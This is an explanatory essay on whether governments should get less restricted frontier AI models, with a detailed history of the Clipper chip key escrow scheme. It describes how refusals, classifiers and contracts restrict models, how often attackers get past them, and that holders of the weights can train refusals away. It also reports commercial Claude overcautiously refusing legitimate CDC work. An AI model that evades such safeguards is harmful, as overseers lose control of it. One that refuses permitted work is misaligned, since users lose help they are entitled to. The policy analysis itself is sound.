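# Should governments get less restricted frontier AI models than the public?

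## How AI models are restricted, and what the crypto wars were about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Providers, the companies that train and supply these models, limit what the public can do with them. Some also supply government agencies, mainly in defence and intelligence, with versions that have fewer limits. In early 2026, the US provider Anthropic quarrelled publicly over this practice with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. Governments and technology companies had already spent three decades arguing over a related question, whether the state should be able to read encrypted messages.

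Two users might each upload two years of another person's messages and call records to an AI model and ask it to work out who that person's associates are and which of them gives the instructions. One user is a private citizen with a grudge against a neighbour. The other is an intelligence analyst whose agency has legal authority to investigate a suspected foreign sabotage network.

The rules in this invented case are real. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds ordinary users of its Claude models, bans tracking people without their consent by monitoring their communications or associations, including by analysing data that someone has already collected. The analyst has exceptions under contract terms that Anthropic announced in 2024 in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. These let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as detecting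 covert sabotage campaigns. If the limits work as intended, Claude will answer the analyst but refuse the citizen.

### Weights, copies and hosted access

Frontier AI models are very long lists of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this many billions of times until the predictions are good. The state's law on frontier AI, *California SB 53* (2025, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly, and the law requires a state department to reconsider the definition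 every year.

Weights are stored as files. Anyone who has the files and enough computers can run the model, copy it or train it further without asking the provider. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

Most users of the leading models have hosted access, which means they send text to computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls and get an answer back, without holding the model's weights. The provider can change the model, add filters or cut off access. Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, then suspended access to both and later restored it, which it could not have done if customers had the weights on their own machines.

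A model on a government's closed network is harder to classify. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once it runs on Department of War systems, and that the company cannot see the department's prompts. This leaves Anthropic with almost as little control as if it had handed over a copy of the model.

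### Three kinds of limit

The court described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training, software that monitors the model in use, and a contract. Other providers also layer their safeguards, since one layer may catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this practice "defence-in-depth".

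Trained refusals are a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. After a model has learned to predict text, its provider trains it further on how to answer. The model responds to sample requests, a grading system scores the answers, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. In the scoring OpenAI has described for GPT-5, an answer loses points for violating the company's safety policies, and loses more for a serious violation. A safe answer earns points for being useful, and a refusal can also earn points if it includes an explanation and a harmless alternative. The resulting habit is stored in the weights, so an engineer can't remove it by deleting a line of code. It is also imperfect, and the model may answer a prohibited request that is phrased oddly or refuse an innocent one. The habit goes wherever the weights go, including onto a closed network, and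 whoever holds the weights can train it away.

Runtime safeguards are separate software that monitors a model's inputs and outputs and can flag or block them. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution and reported that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

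A provider can switch such software off for one customer without retraining anything. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. Giving different classes of user different capabilities or safeguards is called tiered access. Anthropic kept this arrangement for its next release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), selling Fable 5.1 to the general public and restricting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. So governments are not the only customers who can get a less restricted model.

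These safeguards don't stop everyone else either. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. Fable 5 did better, as outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on it in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across the board. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a brief test. A refusal therefore makes the answer harder for the citizen in the example to get, and how much harder depends on the citizen's skill and patience.

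Usage terms are contractual limits on what a customer may do with a model. They can cover things that no software can detect. For example, Anthropic's policy allows tracking people with their consent, as in fraud checks on a bank account, but an uploaded file of transactions does not reliably show whether the person consented. To enforce its terms, the company monitors use and may warn customers, slow their service or close their accounts, all of which requires seeing what customers do. Anthropic cannot see how its models are used in Department of War work, and the court called the usage policy there "a purely contractual limit".

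A government variant is a model supplied to state users with fewer safeguards of any of these kinds than the public version. The 2024 exceptions changed a contract. The later models that Anthropic presented in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* also behave differently, as they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

Providers keep even less restricted versions for themselves, including helpful-only models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, a study from two research fellowship programmes, gives two reasons for having them. Testers learn little about whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon if it refuses to try. Researchers may also need help with sensitive work, such as training a new model to have different values, which an ordinary model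 might resist. A company may therefore already have a model that would answer requests its public model refuses before any government asks for one.

### Encryption and keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The method is usually public, but the key is a secret number that determines how the method scrambles the message. In a toy version, the sender moves every letter along the alphabet by a secret number of places, so a key of 3 turns "cab" into "fde". An eavesdropper who knows the method needs at most 25 tries to read the message, because only 25 different shifts change the letters.

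Real keys are strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the number of bits is the key length. One bit allows two keys, two bits allow four, and n bits allow 2^n. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, because every shorter key can be extended with either a 0 or a 1. It also doubles the work of guessing, because someone trying keys one by one finds the right one about halfway through the list on average.

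Each extra bit in a key doubles the time needed to try every possibility. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 41-bit key in about 37. It would need a little over two years for 56-bit keys and roughly 10^22 years for 128-bit keys. Making the machine a million times faster would offset only 20 of those 128 bits. Using a longer key adds hardly any noticeable delay for the person encrypting the message.

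This arithmetic holds only if the attacker has no better method than trying every key. A flaw in the scrambling can provide one. Some widely used systems, such as RSA, have a mathematical structure that allows faster attacks than guessing, so they need much longer keys. Longer keys also don't protect against someone who has a copy of the key.

It therefore matters a great deal who holds the keys. A company that stores its customers' keys can decrypt their data when a court tells it to. But with Advanced Data Protection, a setting for Apple's iCloud storage service, the user's own devices generate and keep the keys, so Apple cannot read the account even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Exceptional access is any built-in means for the authorities to read data that is otherwise encrypted.

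### The crypto wars in outline

The crypto wars are the disputes since the 1990s over whether governments may weaken, restrict or keep access to encryption. In 1993 the US National Security Agency announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones, according to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the planned system, called key escrow, in which federal agencies would have stored the decryption keys and released them to law enforcement on a court order. The proposal was dead by 1996, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Cold War laws meanwhile restricted the export of encryption software. President Clinton loosened those rules in 1996, and by the turn of the millennium his administration had relaxed them further and dropped its push for domestic controls, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested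 Reality*. After the San Bernardino attack of December 2015, the FBI asked a federal court to order Apple to help it unlock an iPhone, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. Geller's *A complete guide to the new 'Crypto Wars'* dates the public fight to mid-February 2016. The government dropped the case that March, after a third party had opened the phone. In February 2025 Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users, after the UK government had secretly ordered it to retain the ability to read iCloud accounts. A 2026 judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, three members of the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, describes the later events. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Apple brought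 a second legal claim in July 2026, and on 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

### Four answers

The law could be the only limit on how the state uses AI models. Contracts can set this out in an "any lawful use" clause, which lets an agency use a model for anything the law permits. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered in January 2026 that every Department of War contract for AI services include one. In February he demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He argued that a company that forbids certain uses holds a veto over military operations, although nobody elected its executives. If he is right, a government analyst may ask a model for anything the agency's legal powers cover, regardless of the limits on the public.

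Others would give the state narrow exceptions. The public's restrictions would apply to it by default, and the provider would lift some of them for stated users and purposes. How narrow the exceptions should be is debatable. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions kept its bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. In negotiations that began in autumn 2025, it agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Both the 2024 and 2025 versions would allow the analyst's request about a foreign network, but not a request to do the same to the whole population of Ohio.

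Another position is that the state should get the same model as everyone else. A government analyst and a private citizen would then both get refusals, unless the provider loosened the public version enough to answer both. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. A milder form of equal treatment would let agencies apply for the same vetted programmes as private laboratories and security firms, on the same conditions.

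The last position is that nobody should have the capability. Trained refusals cannot achieve this, because the capability stays in the model's weights. The provider would have to keep it out of the model during training, or not build the model. That is easier to imagine for a specialised skill, such as redesigning a virus, than for the request in the example. Working out a person's associates from messages takes little more than careful reading, and a model that could not do it would be of little use for anything else.

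## What "less restricted" means in practice

A government's model can differ from the public's in six ways: when the government gets it, what it is able to do, what it is trained to refuse, what software monitors it, what the contract allows, and who holds the weights. A demand for "unrestricted" access may be about any of these. Hegseth's demand was about the contract, while a Pentagon document that came to light in September 2026 dealt with how often OpenAI's model refuses requests.

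### Six differences

Time of access means how much earlier than the public a customer gets a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used an early model named Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company had the model, and later gave government partners access. Press reports from around that time said the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the space agency NASA were starting to deploy it. A head start requires no change to the model, since an agency could get the public version, with every refusal and filter in place, six weeks early.

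Raw capability is what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. A model that refuses to translate an intercepted message may still be able to translate it, but training a model to comply won't help if it never learned the dialect. When Anthropic launched Claude Gov in June 2025, it advertised better command of languages and dialects that matter to national security, better understanding of intelligence and defence documents, and better interpretation of cybersecurity data. A provider can add such skills without changing what the model refuses. It can also change the safeguards while keeping the same underlying model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

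Developers can change a model's trained refusals on one subject without changing them on others. Claude Gov, for example, refuses less when it handles classified information. If a member of the public has a document stamped "secret", it is probably a leak, and there is some reason for caution. The same caution is a malfunction when the user is an analyst cleared to read the document. Removing it through training need not make the model more likely to help with a nerve agent.

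Runtime safeguards vary in what they detect, whether they can block anything, and who sees the results. A provider could turn a filter that stops dangerous answers into a monitor that only records them, without changing the model's weights.

Usage terms can change while the model and its software stay the same. In 2023 OpenAI's own terms forbade military use, but the Pentagon could access the company's technology through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which TechRadar reports was not subject to the same policies. Looser terms also do not make a model more compliant, so it may still refuse a task that an analyst has written permission to do.

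Custody of the weights means control of the files that make up the model. When custody is transferred, the provider may lose the power to change or withdraw the model, the customer may gain the power to copy or retrain it, or both. For example, a contractor might run a model on a sealed government network where the provider cannot reach it and the agency's staff can only type in questions. The refusals, filters and contract might not change. But once a customer has full control of the weights, the refusals and filters last only as long as that customer wants them or honours a contract that requires them.

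A government model is less restricted than the public one only if its trained refusals, runtime safeguards or usage terms are looser. An agency that gets the public model early, or a version with better Arabic, has an advantage over the public, but its model is not less restricted.

### Claude Gov

The litigation between Anthropic and the Department of War has produced the most detailed public account of a government variant, because the court set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the department had also used Claude Gov, a set of dedicated models, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies.

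The court found that Claude Gov has some of the commercial version's three layers of protection. The training layer is looser but still present, since a model that refuses "less" still refuses some things. Anthropic said that these models went through the same safety testing as its others, but models can pass the same tests and still behave differently.

Claude Gov's runtime safeguards are much weaker. It has what the District Court called a "limited monitoring safeguard", which records risk scores for prompts. Unlike the software on commercial Claude, this safeguard cannot intervene or influence the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If a department employee made an alarming request and the model's training did not lead it to refuse, the software would record a score but would not block the answer. Only the department or its contractors could then act on the request.

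The contract terms changed too. By January 2026, the policy that the department's platform partners had accepted permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. This went further than the 2024 exceptions, which had kept the ban on malicious cyber operations. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare remained throughout. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives a technical reason for keeping them: the company had never tested Claude for either use.

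Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or to a main contractor. The model then stays as it is. Engineers cannot patch it like ordinary software, so improving it means training a new model and replacing the old one. Before a new model goes into use, the department and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that resemble real work, and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with what people would say. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to feedback.

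On the undisputed facts, the company could not disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, although the department had argued that it might. For the same reason, the company could not correct a dangerous flaw in a model already in service or stop a user who was breaking the terms. The department controls when a replacement model arrives. If a department user wants to do something the contract forbids, the only constraints are therefore the model's remaining refusals, the department's own rules, and the department's promise to a supplier that cannot see how the model is being used.

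### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, reached on 27 February 2026, allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Its stated limits on surveillance and weapons refer largely to existing law and department policy. These written terms are looser than Anthropic's two outright bans, but the technical controls are much tighter, by OpenAI's description.

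OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs its own layers of safeguards, which it calls a "safety stack", and keeps "full discretion" over them. The company said it was not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances would help the department, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI would run and update classifiers to check for itself whether the department was respecting three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" score.

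On 2 March the company announced additions to the agreement that prohibit intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial suppliers. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the system. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreement also restricted deployment to "cloud networks".

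OpenAI argued that the cloud restriction rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on an edge device, such as a computer aboard a drone, and its agreement does not allow this. The argument holds for a weapon that has to work without a connection. But a drone with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a model in a distant data centre, and the classifiers, the staff and the contract would then have to prevent that use.

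"Cloud" also doesn't specify whose computers are involved. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI launched for federal agencies in 2025, can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The 2026 agreement is different because OpenAI says it can keep updating its safeguards after deployment. Anthropic has no such access to Claude on the department's systems.

OpenAI said that other AI companies had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov partly fits this description, since its monitor cannot block anything and its two remaining bans are contractual. But OpenAI's version is not necessarily more restricted overall. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the department has broader permission from OpenAI but more practical control over Claude. Which arrangement restricts an official more depends on whether the official is trying to stay within the contract.

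Outsiders cannot check the account against the full agreement, because OpenAI published only selected passages. A former attorney in the Justice Department's National Security Division told The Intercept (2026) that only releasing the contract would clear up what it allows.

### Google and xAI

Less is known about the other two companies that signed prototype deals with the Pentagon in 2025. Google agreed in April 2026 to "all lawful use" of its Gemini model, including in classified settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The news site The Information, which first reported the deal, said Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. CGTN (2026), relaying the same report, adds that Google also agreed to adjust its filters and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

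The contract also states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised this as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

The clause on settings may matter more than how the model is configured at delivery. Gemini could arrive on a classified network with the public version's filters and lose several of them the following week, without a new contract. The reports do not establish whether Google must also retrain the model to refuse less. Filters are usually separate from the model's weights, so Google's duty can be read more narrowly as covering only runtime safeguards.

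xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its Grok model in February 2026, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. Until then Claude had been the only model available on those systems. In March, Senator Warren's office (2026) said it was still unclear what xAI had told the department about Grok's safeguards and data handling, or whether officials had assessed those assurances before granting access.

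On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI), and chip and cloud computing suppliers such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed little about the contracts beyond permission for "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full wording and whether it was the same for all eight companies. Broad permission does not show that Grok refuses fewer requests on a classified network than it does for the public.

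The table shows what is publicly known about these four deployments and, for comparison, Mythos 5, a less restricted model that private organisations can also get.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI, classified networks | Google Gemini, classified networks | xAI Grok, classified networks | Mythos 5, vetted organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time of access** | Separate models, in use since March 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Launched alongside the public Fable 5 |
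| **Raw capability** | Added skill in languages, intelligence documents and cyber data | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Same underlying model as Fable 5 |
| **Trained refusals** | Fewer with classified material | Safety training kept; refusal rate undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Same underlying model as Fable 5 |
| **Runtime safeguards** | Records risk scores; cannot block; Anthropic cannot see the scores | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Undisclosed | Some lifted |
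| **Usage terms** | Foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations allowed; two bans kept | All lawful purposes, with stated limits | All lawful use; no veto for Google | All lawful use | Access for vetted organisations only |
| **Custody of the weights** | Runs on department systems; Anthropic cannot alter or withdraw it | Cloud only | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Hosted access |

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

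In September 2026, reporting on Pentagon contracts called OpenAI's account of its safeguards into question. The Intercept had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The earliest cover the July 2025 deals, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes in areas from logistics to "warfighting". The papers also include a contract that reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers for the other three companies.

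An updated OpenAI contract, version P00003, includes a request for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, which indicates that the company agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the released document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the department had removed it before the final agreement. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). Bliss's denial is narrower because it would still be true if the parties had signed the clause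 in February and replaced it later. Evans's statement rules that out.

There are reasons to doubt that a draft was released by mistake. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, signed documents and had explicitly excluded drafts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested that the released papers might not match the contract the parties had signed. The February signature page shows that the parties agreed to something numbered P00003, and nobody has published a P00003 without the clause. It remains unclear which text they signed.

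Nobody has denied that the Pentagon asked for the wording, but it is less clear what the Pentagon meant by it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, read the phrase as probably meaning "little or no safeguards", which is one possibility. A refusal rate, the share of requests that a model refuses, depends heavily on what people ask.

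Suppose military staff send a model 10,000 requests, 20 of which seek help with a biological weapon. If the model refuses those 20, along with 480 harmless questions about artillery or battlefield wounds, its refusal rate is 5%. Cutting the rate to 0.2% could mean answering all the harmless questions and still refusing the 20, but cutting it to zero would mean answering those too. Either rate could be called "minimal", and the word doesn't specify whether engineers should retrain the model or switch off filters. A contract would be much easier to judge if it named the subjects on which the model should stop refusing.

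Even if the phrase were removed from a contract, OpenAI could still train a model to refuse less. The company said in February that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. Running the same requests through the military and public versions would test that claim, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published such a comparison.

### Hard cases

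The least restricted models that governments are known to have received went to officials whose job was to make the public versions safer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with two government bodies that test AI systems, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave them versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, some of them before release. The testers could develop an attack on a model with no defences and then refine it against better-protected versions. They also received helpful-only models, which helped them score how harmful the answers were, along with internal documents about Anthropic's safeguards and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

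These models fit the definition of a government variant and are technically far less restricted than Claude Gov is known to be. But the testers had them for a narrow purpose, and Anthropic repaired its defences and restructured part of them in response to the flaws they found. Someone who opposes every government variant would have to either oppose this arrangement or make an exception for testing. A benign purpose is no reason to guard such a model less carefully, because an official who misused it would face fewer technical obstacles than almost anyone else.

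In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Government lawyers later raised this repeatedly in the litigation. The District Court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them.

Being part of the state did not automatically give the CDC a less restricted model. Whether it ended up with one depends on how Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If Anthropic had lifted a filter for the CDC alone, the agency would have had a government variant, even if the weights were the same as everyone else's. If it had corrected an overcautious filter for all customers, there would have been no variant. If it had given the CDC the same exemption as a private vaccine laboratory, access would have depended on profession rather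 than government employment. Comparing government scientists only with the average member of the public therefore overstates the state's privilege.

A police detective with a warrant for a suspect's messages might want a model to work out who the suspect's associates are. The detective has legal authority from the state, but the exceptions that Anthropic announced in 2024 were for selected agencies and foreign intelligence. On ordinary commercial terms, the detective is in the same position as the citizen with a grudge. The Pentagon's contracts would not help either, since a city police department is not part of the Department of War. OpenAI's agreement bars domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the military to enforce the law at home, and other applicable law. A provider could write terms for the police that required a warrant and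 leave the model unchanged. The model would then need to answer such requests for customers with a warrant, but it cannot reliably tell a real warrant from a forged one. The provider would have to verify the police force as a customer and rely on it to control its own staff.

A military cyber unit can make the same request for defense or offense, because finding a flaw in software is the first step both in repairing it and in breaking into a computer that runs it. A unit that protects military networks might need only the vetted access that a bank's security team can get. A unit that attacks foreign networks needs permission that the bank doesn't have, which Anthropic's terms of January 2026 gave the Department of War. Either unit's model might still refuse to write an attack, because refusals are trained into the model separately from the terms.

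Neither the existence nor the size of a military contract shows whether the military's model refuses less than the public's. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, reports that a $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch was active when OpenAI announced its additional limits on 2 March. The announcement excluded intelligence agencies "like the NSA" from the new agreement, but Cyber Command is a military command and already had its own contract. Cyber Command and the NSA are closely connected, and have shared a leader, Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board. Even so, the two could use OpenAI's models on different terms.

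## How key escrow worked and why it failed

The Clipper chip would have given everyone the same encryption, but only the US government could have decrypted other people's messages. The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies instead give the government a product that the public cannot have.

The scheme began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that fitted between a phone's handset and its base and encrypted calls with DES, a widely used cipher with 56-bit keys. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed a replacement that let investigators decrypt calls. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by agreeing to buy a significant quantity, and AT&T recalled the DES version.

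In February 1994 the government made the design a federal standard, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets technical standards. The *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) covered sensitive but unclassified voice, fax and data calls. It was voluntary, even for federal agencies.

### The keys in the chip

A Clipper chip encrypted calls with a secret cipher named Skipjack, whose keys were 80 bits long. Trying them all would take about 17 million times as long as trying all DES keys. At the start of each call, the two devices agreed on a new session key, which encrypted the speech in both directions.

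The chip also held two permanent keys: a unit key that no other chip had, and a family key that all the chips shared. It used them to lock up a copy of the session key, which it sent with the call in a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block had three parts:

- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits);
- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- a checksum, a short number calculated partly from the session key, which let the receiving chip detect a false or altered field (16 bits).

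The chip then encrypted the whole block with the family key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received an access field with the right checksum.

Two agencies each held part of the government's copy of every unit key, and neither could use its part alone. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who had reviewed the system for the government, and Miles Smid, who managed the escrow programme at NIST, describe the process in *Key Escrowing Today*. In a secure room, with officers from both agencies present, a workstation generated each unit key and two components from which a machine could rebuild it. NIST took one component and the Treasury Department the other.

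Each of these components was as long as the whole key, though people often call them halves. The workstation chose the first component at random. It made the second by comparing the first with the unit key bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. With four-bit keys, a unit key of 1011 and a first component of 0110 give a second component of 1101. Comparing 0110 with 1101 in the same way gives back 1011. Someone who has only 0110 knows nothing about the unit key, because all 16 possible keys remain equally likely.

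Cutting the 80-bit key into two 40-bit halves would have been much weaker, because an agency holding one half would have had only 2^40 possibilities left to try, and a fast computer can try that many in minutes.

### What an investigator would do

Suppose a court has authorised a wiretap and the agent listening hears only noise. The agent passes the line through a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board that holds the family key. The processor decrypts the outer layer of the access field and displays the chip's serial number, but the session key is still encrypted with the unit key.

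The investigating agency then sends both key-holding agencies a certificate listing the investigators, the wiretap's legal authority and duration, the chip's serial number, and the decrypt processor that will receive the key. A government attorney must also confirm that the wiretap is authorised. At each key-holding agency, two officers open a double-locked safe, copy that chip's key component onto a floppy disk and carry it to the monitoring site.

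Once the officers have loaded both disks, the processor rebuilds the unit key, uses it to recover the session key, and decrypts the call. One chip's unit key is enough to hear both speakers, because they share a session key. The agent can also decrypt calls recorded while the disks were on their way. When the court order expires, the agent must erase the unit key and confirm this to both agencies.

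The automated version was supposed to deliver keys within two hours. When Denning and Smid described the manual version in 1994, the agencies had not yet released a key for a real case.

The time limit on a wiretap depended on people following these procedures. A chip kept the same unit key for life, so an agent who secretly saved a copy could decrypt every later call and any earlier call that someone had recorded. Denning and Smid list many safeguards against this, including audit logs, tamper-evident packaging and a rule that key holders could not operate a decrypt processor. They say they do not estimate how well the safeguards would work.

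### The 16-bit checksum

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how the chip forced its user to send a valid access field. The NSA lent him prototypes of a plug-in computer card that used the same escrow mechanism and agreed to let him publish his findings.

The receiving chip does not know the sender's unit key, so it can check only the access field's checksum, not whether the field contains the session key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so someone trying random 128-bit strings will need 65,536 attempts on average to find one that passes. The sender's own card can test each attempt, because it has the same checking function as the receiver's.

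Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, measured about 38 milliseconds per attempt. A search needs 65,536 attempts on average, which would take about 42 minutes. Half of all searches would succeed within 29 minutes, but a few would take hours. Sixty cards working together would bring the average below 45 seconds. Blaze built a file-encryption program that used the method, and apart from the delay it worked just like the approved version.

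The forgery blocked wiretaps on the forger's own messages, which kept the full protection of Skipjack. It gave nobody a way to read other people's messages. An investigator who decrypted the false field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key, and the recipient would notice nothing wrong.

The attack was also impractical for telephone calls, since few people will wait 42 minutes for a call to connect. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's phone had no external connection for testing access fields and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. Email and stored files were more exposed. Denning and Smid wrote that production cards would count false fields and could pause or lock after too many. Blaze had considered this remedy and noted that an adversary could lock other people's cards by adding noise to their incoming data.

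NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* made the same point about telephone calls, quoting a figure of 28 minutes from an earlier draft. It also maintained that government researchers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access field. NIST explained why in a longer fact sheet, which Ferguson forwarded to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts (*NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, 1994). Communications companies had at first opposed any checksum, because a transmission error in the field could block a legitimate call. They relented on condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the serial number took 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The designers had enlarged the serial number from 25 bits so that several manufacturers could make chips.

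If the seven extra bits for serial numbers had gone to the checksum, the average search on Blaze's card would have taken almost four days. With a 32-bit checksum, it would have taken about five years. The flaw therefore resulted from a compromise between engineering demands. A later version could have fixed it by making the field longer, but that would have required redesigning much of the equipment.

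A longer checksum would not have stopped two people who both wanted to avoid escrow. They could agree to encrypt the access field itself, set the receiving card to generate its own field and accept that one, or buy a different product. NIST conceded in its statement that people trying to avoid wiretaps would probably choose such simpler methods, including devices without escrow.

### Why so few people bought it

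The plan could work only if Clipper phones became common, because officials hoped to catch careless criminals who would use whatever secure phone was nearest, forgetting or not knowing that the government could decrypt it. They did not expect to catch careful criminals.

Demand for Clipper was low. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an expert committee, found that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units of its secure phone device by early 1996. That total overstates demand for Clipper because it includes models without the chip. The model that contained only Clipper went mainly to US government customers. According to Blaze's 2011 account, no other company produced a full product based on the scheme.

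Key escrow failed partly because of price. The Clipper version of AT&T's device cost more than $1,000, while ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software at almost no cost per additional user. Clipper could not move to software because its cipher, Skipjack, had to stay secret. If the NSA had published Skipjack, anyone could have written a program that used the cipher and left out the access field. The design therefore had to stay inside a tamper-resistant chip, which every user had to buy.

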